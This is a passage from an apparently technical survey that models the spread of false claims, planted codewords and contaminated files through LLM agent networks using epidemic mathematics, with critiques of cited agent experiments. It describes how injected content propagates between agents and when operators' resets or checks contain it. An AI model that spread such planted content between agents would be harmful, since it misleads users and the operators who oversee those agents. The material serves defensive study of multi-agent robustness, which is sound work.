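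In some networks, hubs link mostly to one another, and in others mostly to poorly connected nodes. *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* concludes that neither kind of degree correlation can restore the epidemic threshold in an infinitely large scale-free network.

The result applies only in the limit of infinite network size. Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks*, stresses that every finite network has a threshold above zero. This threshold is at least 1/k_max, where k_max is the largest degree, so if no agent has more than 50 links, an infection with β_edge/γ below 0.02 cannot sustain itself. Hubs also matter less when almost every link transmits, as in the EXAM simulation described earlier.

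### Where the approximation fails

Van Mieghem shows that 1/ρ(A) is a lower bound on the true threshold for both SIS and SIR. An operator can use the bound as a safety limit because an infection below it cannot last, though one above it may still die out. The bound is very accurate for a complete network but less so for a star.

The star shows why, because the behaviour survives the hub's recovery only if an infected leaf reinfects the hub. At the supposed threshold of β_edge/γ = 0.1, the share of infected leaves settles at 9.1% if the hub stays infected long enough. When the hub then recovers, each infected leaf has a 9.1% chance of reinfecting it before recovering itself, so the chance that none of the 100 leaves does so is about 44%. The hub often recovers before the leaves reach that level, which makes extinction more likely. Even at β_edge/γ = 0.2, where R0 is 2, the chance of extinction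 is at least 6% each time the hub recovers. The equation omits this risk because it treats the hub and the leaves as independent, although the leaves caught the behaviour from the hub.

The approximation can be much worse for SIR, because the spectral radius includes transmission back and forth between the same two agents, which immunity prevents. On a ring with β_edge = γ, the spectral formula gives R0 = 2, but an outbreak reaches only two agents on average besides the seed. Each new carrier caught the behaviour from one neighbour, so it can infect only the other, and it does so half the time.

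This difference also affects whether large networks have a threshold. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) found that in many networks with fixed links, the largest hub sets the SIS threshold at about 1/√k_max. Above this value, the hub and its neighbours keep reinfecting one another, as in the star, and infect the rest of the network. The SIS threshold therefore approaches zero whenever k_max, the largest degree, grows without limit, even if the network is not scale-free. An SIR hub cannot sustain an epidemic this way because it is infected only once.

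For networks with a degree exponent of 4.5, which have hubs but are not scale-free, the spectral formula predicted SIR thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on network size. A formula based on the average degrees, which leaves out transmission back to the source, predicted 0.31 for every size and agreed much better with the simulations.

Researchers disagreed for years about where the SIS threshold lies in networks with large hubs. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) supports the view that it vanishes in infinitely large random networks whose degree distribution falls off more slowly than an exponential. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras caution that this matters less for real diseases, because people's contacts change. When a hub's contacts keep changing, the same neighbours cannot keep reinfecting it. A team of agents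 with fixed channels is closer to their model than a human population is.

### Agents that differ

The adjacency matrix A shows who can infect whom. The next-generation matrix K also accounts for differences in agents' susceptibility and recovery. Its entry K_ij is the expected number of times agent j infects agent i during one infection of j, if i is initially uninfected and the infection is still rare. R0 is the spectral radius of K. When all agents are alike, K is A multiplied by β_edge/γ.

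If an operator resets the hub of the star four times as often as before, and β_edge/γ stays at 0.2 for the leaves, the hub infects 5 leaves instead of 20 before it recovers. Each leaf still infects 0.2 hubs, so over two generations the number of carriers is multiplied by 5 × 0.2 = 1, and R0 falls from 2 to 1. If the operator reset all 101 agents equally often instead, every agent's recovery rate would have to double to produce the same reduction. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives the general condition for networks whose nodes each have their own recovery rate.

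### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for safety

Agents usually communicate for a reason, so cutting links to limit spread also removes useful communication. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask whether a network can have enough links for agents to correct one another's mistakes without having so many that a false claim spreads.

The model has four states, which an observer can identify from the messages. A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction of it in its active record. An exposed agent has received the claim but not repeated it. An infectious agent asserts or forwards the claim as true. A corrected agent has rejected the claim and still has the evidence for doing so. Exposed agents can become infectious or go straight to corrected, and infectious agents can be corrected later. A susceptible agent can also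 verify the matter before receiving the claim. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again once the evidence is no longer in its record.

Each entry of the next-generation matrix is the product of three quantities:

K_ij = (chance that i is susceptible) × (chance that i adopts the claim if exposed) × (expected exposures from j while j is infectious)

The product of the first two is the agent's effective susceptibility, written u here and q in the paper. If advance checks leave two thirds of agents susceptible, and half of those assert the claim after receiving it, u = 1/3. Advance checks and early rejection both lower u, while faster correction reduces the number of exposures each carrier causes.

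Niu and colleagues model accuracy with a simple majority vote, in which each agent combines its own answer with one from each neighbour. They assume that answers are independent and equally likely to be right, and that ties are broken at random. In their example, 32 agents each answer correctly 65% of the time, and the target is 90% accuracy after the vote. An agent with 14 links has 15 answers, and the majority is right 88.7% of the time. A 15th link adds nothing, because an even number of answers allows ties, which cancel the gain from the extra answer. With 16 links accuracy reaches 90.1%, so each agent needs at least 16.

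Each link also carries an expected 0.12 exposures during one infection. If every agent has k links, then R0 = 0.12uk, where u is susceptibility. With 16 links per agent, R0 reaches 1 when u = 1/(0.12 × 16) = 0.52. If susceptibility is higher than this, no network can meet both requirements.

| Effective susceptibility, u | R0 with 16 links | R0 with 31 links | Numbers of links that meet both requirements |
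|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

In the last row, agents could have at most 12 links each without pushing R0 above 1, and with 12 links the majority would be right only 87% of the time. The designer would have to accept lower accuracy or make agents check claims more carefully.

Niu and colleagues also prove that an even distribution of links is safest. If every agent needs at least 16 links, the spectral radius is at least 16, and it equals 16 when each agent has exactly that many. Giving some agents extra links cannot lower it.

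The weakest assumption is that agents' answers are independent. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If they are all wrong on more than 10% of questions, adding links cannot raise accuracy to 90%, though each link still gives errors another way to spread. The calculation also treats accuracy and contagion separately, but in a real system, a false claim that spreads between agents would make their votes less independent.

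### Exposure per link and per sender

Adding links raises R0 in this example because each link carries the same exposure, so an agent with twice as many links causes twice as many exposures. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that posts in a shared channel, since it does no extra work to reach each additional reader. The coding-team layouts of Papadopoulos and colleagues had a similar effect, as a seed with five links could reach more teammates directly than a seed with one.

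An agent that can send only a fixed number of messages is different. Doubling its links halves the number of messages on each. Niu and colleagues show that if every infectious agent causes b exposures in total, divided equally among its outgoing links, then

R0 = ub

whatever the network looks like, provided that every agent can send to at least one other and all are equally susceptible. In the star, the hub now sends b/100 exposures to each leaf, while each leaf sends all b to the hub. Over two generations the expected exposures are 100 × (b/100) × b = b², or b per generation. The hub's advantage has disappeared.

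The same algebra applies when readers have the fixed budget. If each agent reads a fixed amount of content and divides its attention equally among its sources, adding sources does not change R0. An agent that reads the same number of posts at every heartbeat may be closer to this case than to one with fixed exposure per link.

### Simulations and a six-agent experiment

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of their model with 32 agents, varying the number of links from 8 to 30. They counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. With fixed exposure per link and u = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links, where R0 is 0.64, and in 19.6% at 30 links, where R0 is 1.2. With u = 2/3, the share rose from 26.6% at 16 links to 58.4% at 30. The gradual increase through R0 = 1 is expected in such a small population.

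When each sender had a fixed budget of 1.8 exposures, R0 did not change with the number of links, but the share of runs with an outbreak did. At R0 = 1.2, that share ranged from 16% to 28%. One likely reason is that agents with few links send more repeat messages to neighbours that already have the claim, and the early threshold does not account for these repeats. All these simulations used the model's own rules, so they check the mathematics but not whether real agents behave the same way.

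A separate experiment used six copies of grok-4.3. The researchers wrote 36 fictional questions, each with two possible answers, and gave one agent a false answer to pass on. Each of the other agents had a private source pointing to the correct answer. The prompt included the reliability of every source, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 for private sources and was always 0.80 for a neighbour's report. Each agent answered once, when the false claim first reached it.

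| | 2 links each | 4 links each | 5 links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents infected directly by the seed (36 questions) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of exposed neighbours that adopted the claim | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of non-seed agents ever infected (12 questions) | 20% | 33% | 33% |

A seed with more links infected more agents only because it reached more of them. The researchers followed the claim to the end for just 12 of the questions, a small sample for judging how far it spreads.

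A larger sample of the same kind would add little, however, because the design determined the result. In all 420 decisions the model followed the more reliable source. It adopted the false answer if its private source had a reliability of 0.74 or 0.78, was unsure at 0.80 and kept the correct answer above that. Two of the six reliability levels were low enough for the model to adopt the false answer, and the design gave each level to each agent equally often. A seed with k links therefore had to infect k/3 neighbours on average, which gives exactly the figures in the first row. Niu and colleagues accept that this tests whether the model follows instructions, not how readily agents spread errors on their own.

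First-generation counts can mislead in a small team. In the complete network, the seed infected 1.67 agents on average, but those agents never infected others because the claim had already reached every agent that would accept it.

### Preferences passed on through evaluation

Agents can also influence one another by judging each other's work. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studied three copies of DeepSeek-chat whose evaluation prompts favoured step-by-step reasoning, evidence or neither. Each agent chose among five ways of answering, such as arguing by analogy or breaking the problem into parts. In each round it produced two answers, another agent picked the better one, and the first agent became slightly more likely to use the winning approach again.

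Liu measured how far the agent's preferences had moved from where they began after 20 rounds. The six influence coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In a chain, multiplying the coefficients of three successive steps gave about 0.013, which Liu interprets as near-complete loss of the original preference. In a fully connected network, the matrix of coefficients had a spectral radius of 1.39, which Liu interprets as a cascade.

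Liu's matrix has ones on its diagonal, representing each agent's influence on itself, which raise the spectral radius above 1 whenever the agents influence one another at all. The value above 1 is therefore not evidence of an epidemic threshold. Including the diagonal amounts to assuming that preferences never fade, as in the SI model, where any transmission leads to growth. Without the diagonal, the spectral radius is 0.39. Liu acknowledges the problem and suggests that later work omit it.

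Liu also ran the fully connected network and found that the diversity of each agent's preferences fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. But the agents began with equal preferences for all five approaches, which is the maximum diversity, so any change would have reduced it.

It is also unclear how much of the measured influence came from the evaluators. The coefficient measures how far preferences moved, whether or not they moved towards the evaluator's. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the coefficients averaged 0.13 in one comparison, compared with 0.20 for real evaluators, and 0.17 in another, compared with 0.15. Neither difference was statistically significant. Multiplying three coefficients of 0.17 gives 0.005, so coin flips would also appear to produce near-complete loss in a chain.

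Using a majority vote of three evaluators instead of a single evaluator reduced the coefficient by an average of 69% over four repetitions. In a mixed group of models, giving all evaluators the same neutral prompt produced more movement than giving them different preferences, perhaps because the models shared tendencies that the different prompts partly offset. Liu ran the neutral version only once, and both results still need to be confirmed.

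### Hubs on Moltbook

We can partly tell from Moltbook's comments which agents read each other's posts. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and drew a link whenever one agent replied to another. The resulting network had 5,981 agents and 70,145 links. The average path between two agents was 2.9 steps, so content could in principle cross the network in a few steps. Highly connected agents mostly interacted with poorly connected ones, as in a star-shaped network.

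Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found the same pattern among 17,417 agents a few days later. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hubs tended to interact with poorly connected agents more than they would in random networks with the same degrees, so differences in how active agents were cannot alone explain this tendency.

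These hubs would make the threshold very low if content flowed equally in both directions. But a comment shows only that the commenter has probably read the post, so it is evidence of transmission from the author to the commenter. If a hub sends content to 100 agents that send nothing to the hub or to one another, the spectral radius is zero. The hub can still infect many agents directly, but they don't pass the content on.

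Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that Moltbook's hubs mostly either comment widely or attract many commenters, but not both. In their sample of the first 12 days, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no agent received comments from more than 423. None of the 20 agents ranked highest for commenting on others were among the 20 ranked highest for attracting comments. Prolific commenters see a lot of content but may have few readers, while popular authors may read little.

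The rare agents that both read widely and are widely read are probably more important for spread than their popularity suggests. One account, eudaemon_0, received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. Another, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 but commented on posts by only 12. In a randomly wired network, an agent's contribution to R0 is proportional to the number of agents it reads multiplied by the number that read it. If comments are a proxy for reading, eudaemon_0 contributes about 49 times as much as Senator_Tommy, although it has only about 1.5 times as many commenters.

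Estimates of the share of links that run both ways differ widely, from 20% in Holtz's study to 1% in Price and colleagues'. Much of the gap may come from sampling. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to the same date as Price and colleagues, whose sample therefore had about 7% of the posts and 10% of the comments. If 20% of links run both ways, but a sample contains the return link for only 7% to 10% of them, the measured share would be 1.4% to 2%.

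The difference affects the threshold. If a fifth of the 423 agents that commented on eudaemon_0's posts also read its replies or received comments from it, they and eudaemon_0 would form a two-way star with about 85 leaves and a spectral radius of 9.2. If only 1% did, the star would have four leaves and a spectral radius of 2.

Even a two-way hub can sustain an infection only while it stays active. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports no accounts that remained dominant from day to day, which makes long-term reinfection by one hub less likely. However, these networks are built from comments, so they omit links to agents that read a post and store its content without replying. The real network probably has many more routes from popular authors to their readers.

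## How timing changes spread

Two behaviours can have the same R0 and spread at very different speeds, as in the earlier example with doubling times of 1.4 and 69 rounds. On a real platform, an observer can usually measure how fast carriers are multiplying but not R0 itself, and needs one more piece of timing information to calculate it.

### From growth rate to R0

Early in an outbreak, the number of carriers grows in proportion to exp(rt), where r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/r, so carriers that double every 10 rounds have r = 0.069 per round. The other quantity needed is the generation interval, T, the average time between an agent's infection and the infections it causes.

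In the SIS and SIR equations r = β − γ, and dividing by γ gives R0 = 1 + r/γ. An agent is still infectious after time t with probability exp(−γt), so the infections it causes come 1/γ after its own on average. That makes T = 1/γ and

R0 = 1 + rT

This assumes that infectious periods vary exponentially and that agents can infect others immediately. If every carrier instead infects others exactly T after its own infection, the number of new carriers grows by a factor of R0 every T rounds, so

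R0 = exp(rT)

Both formulas are special cases of the Euler–Lotka equation, which *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* gives as

1 = R0 ∫ exp(−rt)·g(t) dt

where g(t) is the distribution of generation intervals. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* solves it for gamma distributions, a family whose shape parameter a controls how regular the intervals are. The result can be written R0 = (1 + rT/a)^a. Setting a = 1 gives the exponential case, and very large values of a approach the fixed interval.

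| R0 if carriers double every 10 rounds | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential intervals (a = 1) | 1.35 | 1.69 | 2.4 |
| Gamma intervals with a = 4 | 1.39 | 1.90 | 3.3 |
| Fixed interval | 1.41 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Growth alone therefore shows only that R0 is above 1. The same growth curve could come from an SIR outbreak that eventually reaches 47% of agents (R0 = 1.35) or one that reaches 98% (R0 = 4).

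Tracing infections back to their sources tends to underestimate T. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* points out that the formulas need the intervals that would occur in a fully susceptible, randomly mixing population, which differ from the observed ones. One reason is that most carriers in a growing outbreak were infected recently, so short intervals are overrepresented. If true intervals are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 rounds and the number of carriers doubles every 10 rounds, the traced intervals average 1/(γ + r) = 8.4 rounds, which gives an R0 of 1.6 instead of 2.4.

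*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured generation intervals directly in simulated workplaces of 30 agents that exchanged files. The median was 10 time steps, and the middle half of the intervals lay between 7 and 16. The paper attributes this mainly to the schedule. The task counts support that explanation, since about 190 tasks over 60 steps gave each agent a turn roughly every 9.5 steps. The measured intervals were more regular than exponential intervals with the same median, which would have quartiles of about 4 and 20, so neither formula applies exactly.

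Agents infected in the first 15 steps went on to infect 1.66 others on average. With this value and T = 10, the first formula gives a doubling time of 10.5 steps and the second gives 13.7. But starting from three seeds, infections could double only a little more than three times before reaching the whole group of 30. They grew roughly linearly, so these runs cannot show which formula is more accurate.

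### The clocks of an agent population

An agent population runs on several clocks, and changing one of them can alter the speed of an outbreak, its R0 or both.

| Clock | What it mainly sets | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat round | real time per round | spread takes twice as long; R0 stays the same if recovery also goes by rounds |
| Time between wake-ups | β and T | contacts per hour halve; the effect on R0 depends on what drives recovery |
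| Session length | p, or γ if sessions leave nothing behind | more exposure per contact, or a longer infection |
| Memory lifetime | γ and T | infections last twice as long; R0 doubles if contacts continue at the same rate |

Suppose agents wake every 30 minutes and message one other agent each time, each message has probability p = 0.1 of infecting its recipient, and infections last 10 hours on average. Then the transmission rate β is 0.2 per hour and the recovery rate γ is 0.1 per hour, so R0 = 2 and the number of carriers doubles every 6.9 hours. Suppose an operator then makes the agents wake every hour instead. If infections end because owners reset their agents after 10 hours on average, R0 falls to 1. If infections end because memory holds only the last 20 wake-ups, they now last 20 hours, so R0 stays at 2 and the doubling time rises to 13.9 hours.

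Memory often works in the second way. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, and each agent remembers only a fixed number of the labels it has heard most recently. An agent in a busy conversation therefore forgets each label sooner. The albums in *Agent Smith* work the same way.

Session length can affect spread in two ways. In the chain meetings of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents took turns in a fixed rotation, received messages at the start of their turns and often exchanged four or more messages. A longer meeting would give the carrier more chances to persuade the same newcomer, which raises p without adding contacts. If a session ends with a wiped context and no saved files, the infectious period lasts only as long as the session, so the carrier must reach someone else before it ends.

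The schedule also influences how much agents say. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulated email traffic under three schedules: waking all agents at fixed intervals, letting each agent choose its next mailbox check, and sampling wake-up times from real activity patterns. It found that agents are unnaturally responsive, and that waking them at fixed intervals produced far too many messages. If agents answer at every wake-up, the transmission rate β is almost proportional to the wake-up rate, which would not be true of people who open their mail without answering it.

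How long a message waits depends on how regularly its recipient wakes, as well as how often. If the recipient wakes exactly every 30 minutes, a message that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. If the gaps between wake-ups are exponentially distributed with the same 30-minute average, the average wait is 30 minutes. If the recipient repeats a cycle of nine three-minute gaps and one 273-minute gap, the average gap is still 30 minutes, but the average wait is about two hours because most messages arrive during the long gap.

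Human communication comes in bursts separated by uneven gaps. *Path lengths, correlations, and centrality in temporal networks* (2011) cites observations that these bursts slow the spread of information, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that the uneven gaps violate the constant-rate assumption of the standard models. Agents that act at regular intervals could therefore pass content on faster than people who exchange the same number of messages. Some simulations use irregular timing instead. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), agents first log in at random times, then choose when to be active next, and the program adds a random shift to the time they choose.

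### Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updates

Agents that update simultaneously see only what others wrote in earlier rounds, while agents that take turns can also read what others wrote earlier in the current round. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) defines both arrangements for simulated discussions.

Suppose five agents form a chain, content starts with the first, and each agent reads its messages and then writes to the next one. The fifth agent reads the content in round 5 if all the agents update simultaneously or take turns from last to first, but in round 1 if they take turns from first to last. If the order is randomised afresh each round, the content takes 3.2 rounds on average to reach the fifth agent. An observer who assumed that content crosses one link per round would mistake the first-to-last case for a far more contagious behaviour.

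The order of steps within one agent's update can change R0. In an example from Swailem and colleagues, simulated predators reproduce less if the program checks whether they die before letting them hunt. In the ten-agent example at the start, each carrier caused an average of one infection per round and then had an even chance of recovering, so R0 was 2. If the program checked for recovery first, half the carriers would send messages in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, so R0 would be ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. This swap moves the population from well above the threshold to exactly on it, although Swailem and colleagues expect such choices to change effective rates without much altering the qualitative outcome.

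Experiments with language models rarely isolate these effects. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) randomised which agent spoke first but kept the order within rounds fixed, and notes that sequence effects may remain. *Physics of Agents* (2026) varied the schedule. Its main experiment updated 32 agents in simultaneous rounds, and a second let each agent update at random times, about four times per run. An agent sent its current answer before reconsidering it, so it did not send a changed answer until its next turn.

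*Physics of Agents* tracked answers to questions, though, and the email study compared traffic patterns. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured R0 for the same behaviour under two schedules, so it is unknown how much timing matters in real agent populations.

### The order of contacts

Suppose B talks to C on Monday and A talks to B on Tuesday. A network diagram shows a path from A through B to C, but nothing A tells B can reach C, because B's conversation with C is already over. Content from C can still reach A. *Concurrency measures in the era of temporal network epidemiology* (2020) uses a similar three-person example and adds that spread is possible in both directions if the two pairs alternate their contacts.

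A temporal network records when each contact takes place. Infection can travel only along time-respecting paths, in which every contact comes later than the one before it. *Temporal Networks* (2011) notes that links need not be transitive, meaning that A may reach B and B may reach C even though A cannot reach C.

If each link on a path carries one contact at a random moment, the contacts on a two-link path happen in the right order for content to travel along it half the time. For a three-link path the chance is one in six, and for a four-link path it is one in 24. The average path in Holtz's Moltbook network had 2.9 links, so a map of who replied to whom may greatly overstate how far a post could have travelled. The overstatement is smaller when the same agents meet repeatedly, because content that isn't passed on at one contact can be passed on at a later one.

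An agent that picks up a behaviour from one contact and meets another later can pass it on only if it is still infected at the second meeting. Longer memory therefore lets behaviours spread along paths that would break if the agent forgot sooner, even if each contact is no more likely to transmit them.

Leitch et al. (2019), in *Toward epidemic thresholds on temporal networks*, suggest the share of paths that are not time-respecting as a rough guide to how inaccurate a static network would be. *Temporal networks of face-to-face human interactions* (2013) simulated SI outbreaks on recorded human contacts and found that the fastest routes passed through more people than the shortest routes in the static network. For example, if two people next meet in the evening but a chain of three others connects them by noon, the infection can arrive sooner through the chain.

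*The Structure of Spreading on Temporal Networks* (2026) accounts for timing without simulating every outbreak. It converts the record of contacts into an event graph, a static diagram that links contacts only to later ones. The connected parts of this graph give the expected outbreak size and the epidemic threshold, so the method would suit agent platforms that already log the time of every message.

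Some agent systems fix the order in which agents act. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built with LangChain, a software toolkit for connecting language models, in which four agents each run once in sequence. An error by the first agent can reach the other three, but an error by the reviewer, which runs last, can reach none. In a group chat built with AutoGen, the system chooses the next speaker as the conversation proceeds and everyone reads a shared history, so content from any speaker can reach all later ones.

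*Share-Borne AI Virus* rules out the blocked case, at least in its smaller test set, by using simulated workplaces in which a time-respecting path leads from the seed to every agent. The high infection rates in that set therefore apply to workflows in which order delays contagion but never prevents it. In the larger workplaces, the time of an agent's first turn correlated with the time of its infection at 0.96, so the schedule largely determined when agents caught the content.

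### Latent stages

An agent may carry content for some time before it can pass it on, for example because it has saved a note that will not load until the next session. Epidemiologists call this a latent stage, and adding an exposed group (E) to the SIR model gives the SEIR model. If agents leave the latent stage at a constant rate κ, the growth rate satisfies

(1 + r/κ)(1 + r/γ) = R0

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 per round, R0 is 2, and the number of carriers doubles every 1.4 rounds if there is no latent stage. Adding a latent stage that lasts two rounds on average (κ = 0.5) lengthens the doubling time to 3.3 rounds. R0 is still β/γ = 2, because each carrier eventually infects as many others as before. An SIR outbreak therefore still reaches 80% of the population. In the SIS version, half the agents still carry the behaviour in the long run, but at any time only half of these carriers can pass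 it on.

A longer latent period lowers R0 if agents can reject the content while it is latent, as in the model by Niu and colleagues. Suppose a checker examines each agent's new notes once per round and has a 20% chance of removing the content. After two rounds, 64% of exposed agents still have it, which lowers R0 from 2 to 1.28. After four rounds, 41% do, and R0 is 0.82. Holding new memories back for longer can therefore stop an outbreak, but without the checker it would only slow the spread.

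### Early and late intervention

If carriers double every 12 hours, a three-day delay allows six doublings, so an operator who could have dealt with 10 carriers faces 640. This factor of 64 applies only while nearly all agents are susceptible. After that, the effect of the delay depends on whether agents recover.

The table assumes that 0.1% of agents are infected on day 0, that the number infected initially doubles every 12 hours, and that R0 is 2 in the SIS and SIR models. The intervention stops all new infections but does not cure existing ones.

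| | Stopped on day 0 | Stopped on day 3 | Stopped on day 6 | Never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI: infected permanently | 0.1% | 6% | 80% | 100% |
| SIS: infected when transmission stops | 0.1% | 6% | 45% | 50% (long run) |
| SIS: infected three days later | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% (long run) |
| SIR: ever infected | 0.1% | 11% | 68% | 80% |

In the SI model, agents infected during the delay stay infected, so an operator who intervenes late must also clear those infections. An SIS population recovers by itself once transmission stops, so even a late intervention ends an infection that would otherwise have continued indefinitely. The delay still adds six days of whatever harm infected agents do.

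Late action achieves least in the SIR model. By day 6 the outbreak has passed its peak, and stopping it then reduces the final size only from 80% to 68%. An operator who intervened at that point would see infections fall quickly and might credit the intervention, although most of the decline would have happened anyway. A fair evaluation has to compare the final size with and without the measure.

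### What a short experiment can miss

In a short experiment, slow recovery looks like permanent adoption. At a recovery rate of γ = 0.02 per round, about 90% of carriers are still infected after five rounds. Even in the long run, an SIS population with this recovery rate and a transmission rate of β = 1 settles at 98% infected, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% reached in an SI model.

Xie and colleagues' calibration experiment illustrates the difficulty of estimating recovery rates. They planted a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and checked which agents repeated it. They ran each of four network layouts 20 times, for five rounds per run, with all agents acting simultaneously in each round. The best-fitting recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025 per round. Even the highest rate implies an average infection of 40 rounds, eight times the length of a run. When every agent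 in a run became infected early, the researchers recorded all of them as infected for the remaining rounds, so any later recovery in that run would be missing from the data.

R0 is especially uncertain here. For the fully connected team, the fitted transmission probability of 0.37 per link and γ of 0.025 give an R0 of 59. With γ = 0.01 it would be 148, and with γ = 0 it has no finite value. Xie and colleagues note that the ratio is unreliable when γ is close to zero and rely instead on whether transmission exceeds recovery. This comparison can predict early growth, but it does not show whether the codeword would ever disappear. EXAM, with five rounds of opinion updates, has a similar limitation.

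A better test of permanence would isolate infected agents from further exposure and measure how long each one keeps the behaviour. If γ were 0.02, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no recovery in 150 agent-rounds (30 agents observed for five rounds each). This calculation holds only if agents recover at a constant rate. If memory drops the content after exactly 20 rounds, a five-round test will miss the recovery however many agents it includes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* followed 1,473 infected agents and found practically no loss from memory at intervals of up to 15 steps, which is strong evidence against steady forgetting but does not rule out a clean-up at step 50.

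Short runs can also make transmission chains look weaker than they are. In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which lasted 10 to 20 steps, 76% of chains among copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a fourth hop. But 65 of the 69 runs ended while the chain might still have been active. The paper therefore treated such chains as censored, meaning their final length is unknown, and estimated that 85% would still be active at the seventh hop.

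The paper counted a chain as unfinished if it had reached a new hop in the last three steps or if every agent in the run was infected. In these runs, 90% of the delays between hops lasted three steps or less, and windows of two or four steps gave similar results. But runs this short cannot contain very long delays. In one of the 60-step simulations, where agents acted less often, the spread from one seed stopped for 23 steps, then reached five more agents because files it had already contaminated were still in circulation.

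## Behaviours that need repeated exposure

An agent may ignore one peer's advice to switch software libraries but follow it when three peers agree. The models described so far leave this out because they are models of simple contagion, which treat each exposure as a separate chance of infection, whatever its source. In complex contagion, exposures from different sources reinforce one another, so a second or third source is more likely to succeed than the first.

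Reinforcement is different from repetition. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, compare repetition to tossing the same coin twice, which is more likely to produce a head than tossing it once. If each exposure has a 20% chance of infecting an agent, three exposures have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³), and this is still simple contagion. In their model, an exposure succeeds with probability p₁ until the agent has met a set number of different carriers, and with probability p₂ from then on. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the contagion is simple. The other extreme is what Sharma and Singh (2026), in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, call k-complex contagion, where an agent adopts a behaviour when at least k of its neighbours have adopted it.

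### A critical mass

Suppose a susceptible agent adopts a behaviour only if two agents that it meets at random both carry it. The chance of that is I², so the SIS equation becomes

dI/dt = βI²(1 − I) − γI

Here β is the rate at which a susceptible agent would adopt the behaviour if every other agent carried it. In the simple model, β is also the number of agents a lone carrier infects per unit of time. When adoption needs repeated exposure, a lone carrier infects nobody, so R0 is zero in a large population, whatever the value of β.

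The infected share I stays constant when I(1 − I) = γ/β. With β = 5 and γ = 1, this becomes I² − I + 0.2 = 0, and the solutions are 28% and 72%. Below 28%, recoveries outnumber new infections and the behaviour dies out. Between 28% and 72% it grows, and above 72% it shrinks back. The population therefore has two stable outcomes, zero and 72%, separated by a critical mass of 28%.

| β, with γ = 1 | Simple contagion: long-run level | Complex contagion: tipping point | Complex contagion: stable level above it |
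|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | none | none |
| 4.5 | 78% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 28% | 72% |
| 8 | 88% | 15% | 85% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

With simple contagion at β = 5, R0 is 5, and a single agent with the behaviour starts a lasting outbreak 80% of the time if infectious periods are exponentially distributed. With complex contagion at the same β, if 1% of agents start with the behaviour, that share shrinks almost as fast as it would if no agent passed the behaviour on.

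In the simple model, the endemic level falls gradually to zero as β falls towards γ. In the complex model, the behaviour survives only if β is at least 4γ, because I(1 − I) cannot exceed ¼. When β is exactly 4γ, half the population still carries the behaviour, and any further reduction in β makes it collapse.

A single thorough clean-up can also end a complex contagion. If an operator resets two thirds of the carriers when 72% of agents are infected, the infected share falls to 24%, which is below the tipping point, and the remaining carriers recover without further help. In the simple model, the same clean-up leaves 27% of agents infected, and the infection grows back to 80%.

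Many behaviours probably spread in both ways, with a small chance of success from one source and a larger chance from several. If one source succeeds at rate 0.5 and pairs of sources add the βI² term with β = 5, the infection term is (0.5I + 5I²)(1 − I). With γ = 1, R0 is 0.5, so an outbreak from a single seed dies out. But the tipping point is now 13% of the population, and a seed larger than that brings the share of agents with the behaviour to 77%. An operator who measured R0 with single seeds would wrongly conclude that the behaviour could not spread.

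### Measuring how a model responds to its peers

Researchers can directly measure how a language model responds to its peers by varying how many of them the prompt describes as having adopted something. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. The main claims tested were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. Each prompt gave the number of peers, out of ten, that had accepted the claim, and asked the model to answer with one word, "adopt" or "decline". The researchers calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the two words.

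The chance that a model accepted a temperature followed an S-shaped curve, rising from near zero when few peers endorsed it to near one when many did. For Mistral, the chance passed 50% at 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The source also mattered, as Qwen needed three endorsements from professional meteorologists to accept a plausible temperature, but 9.4 from people known for spreading rumours.

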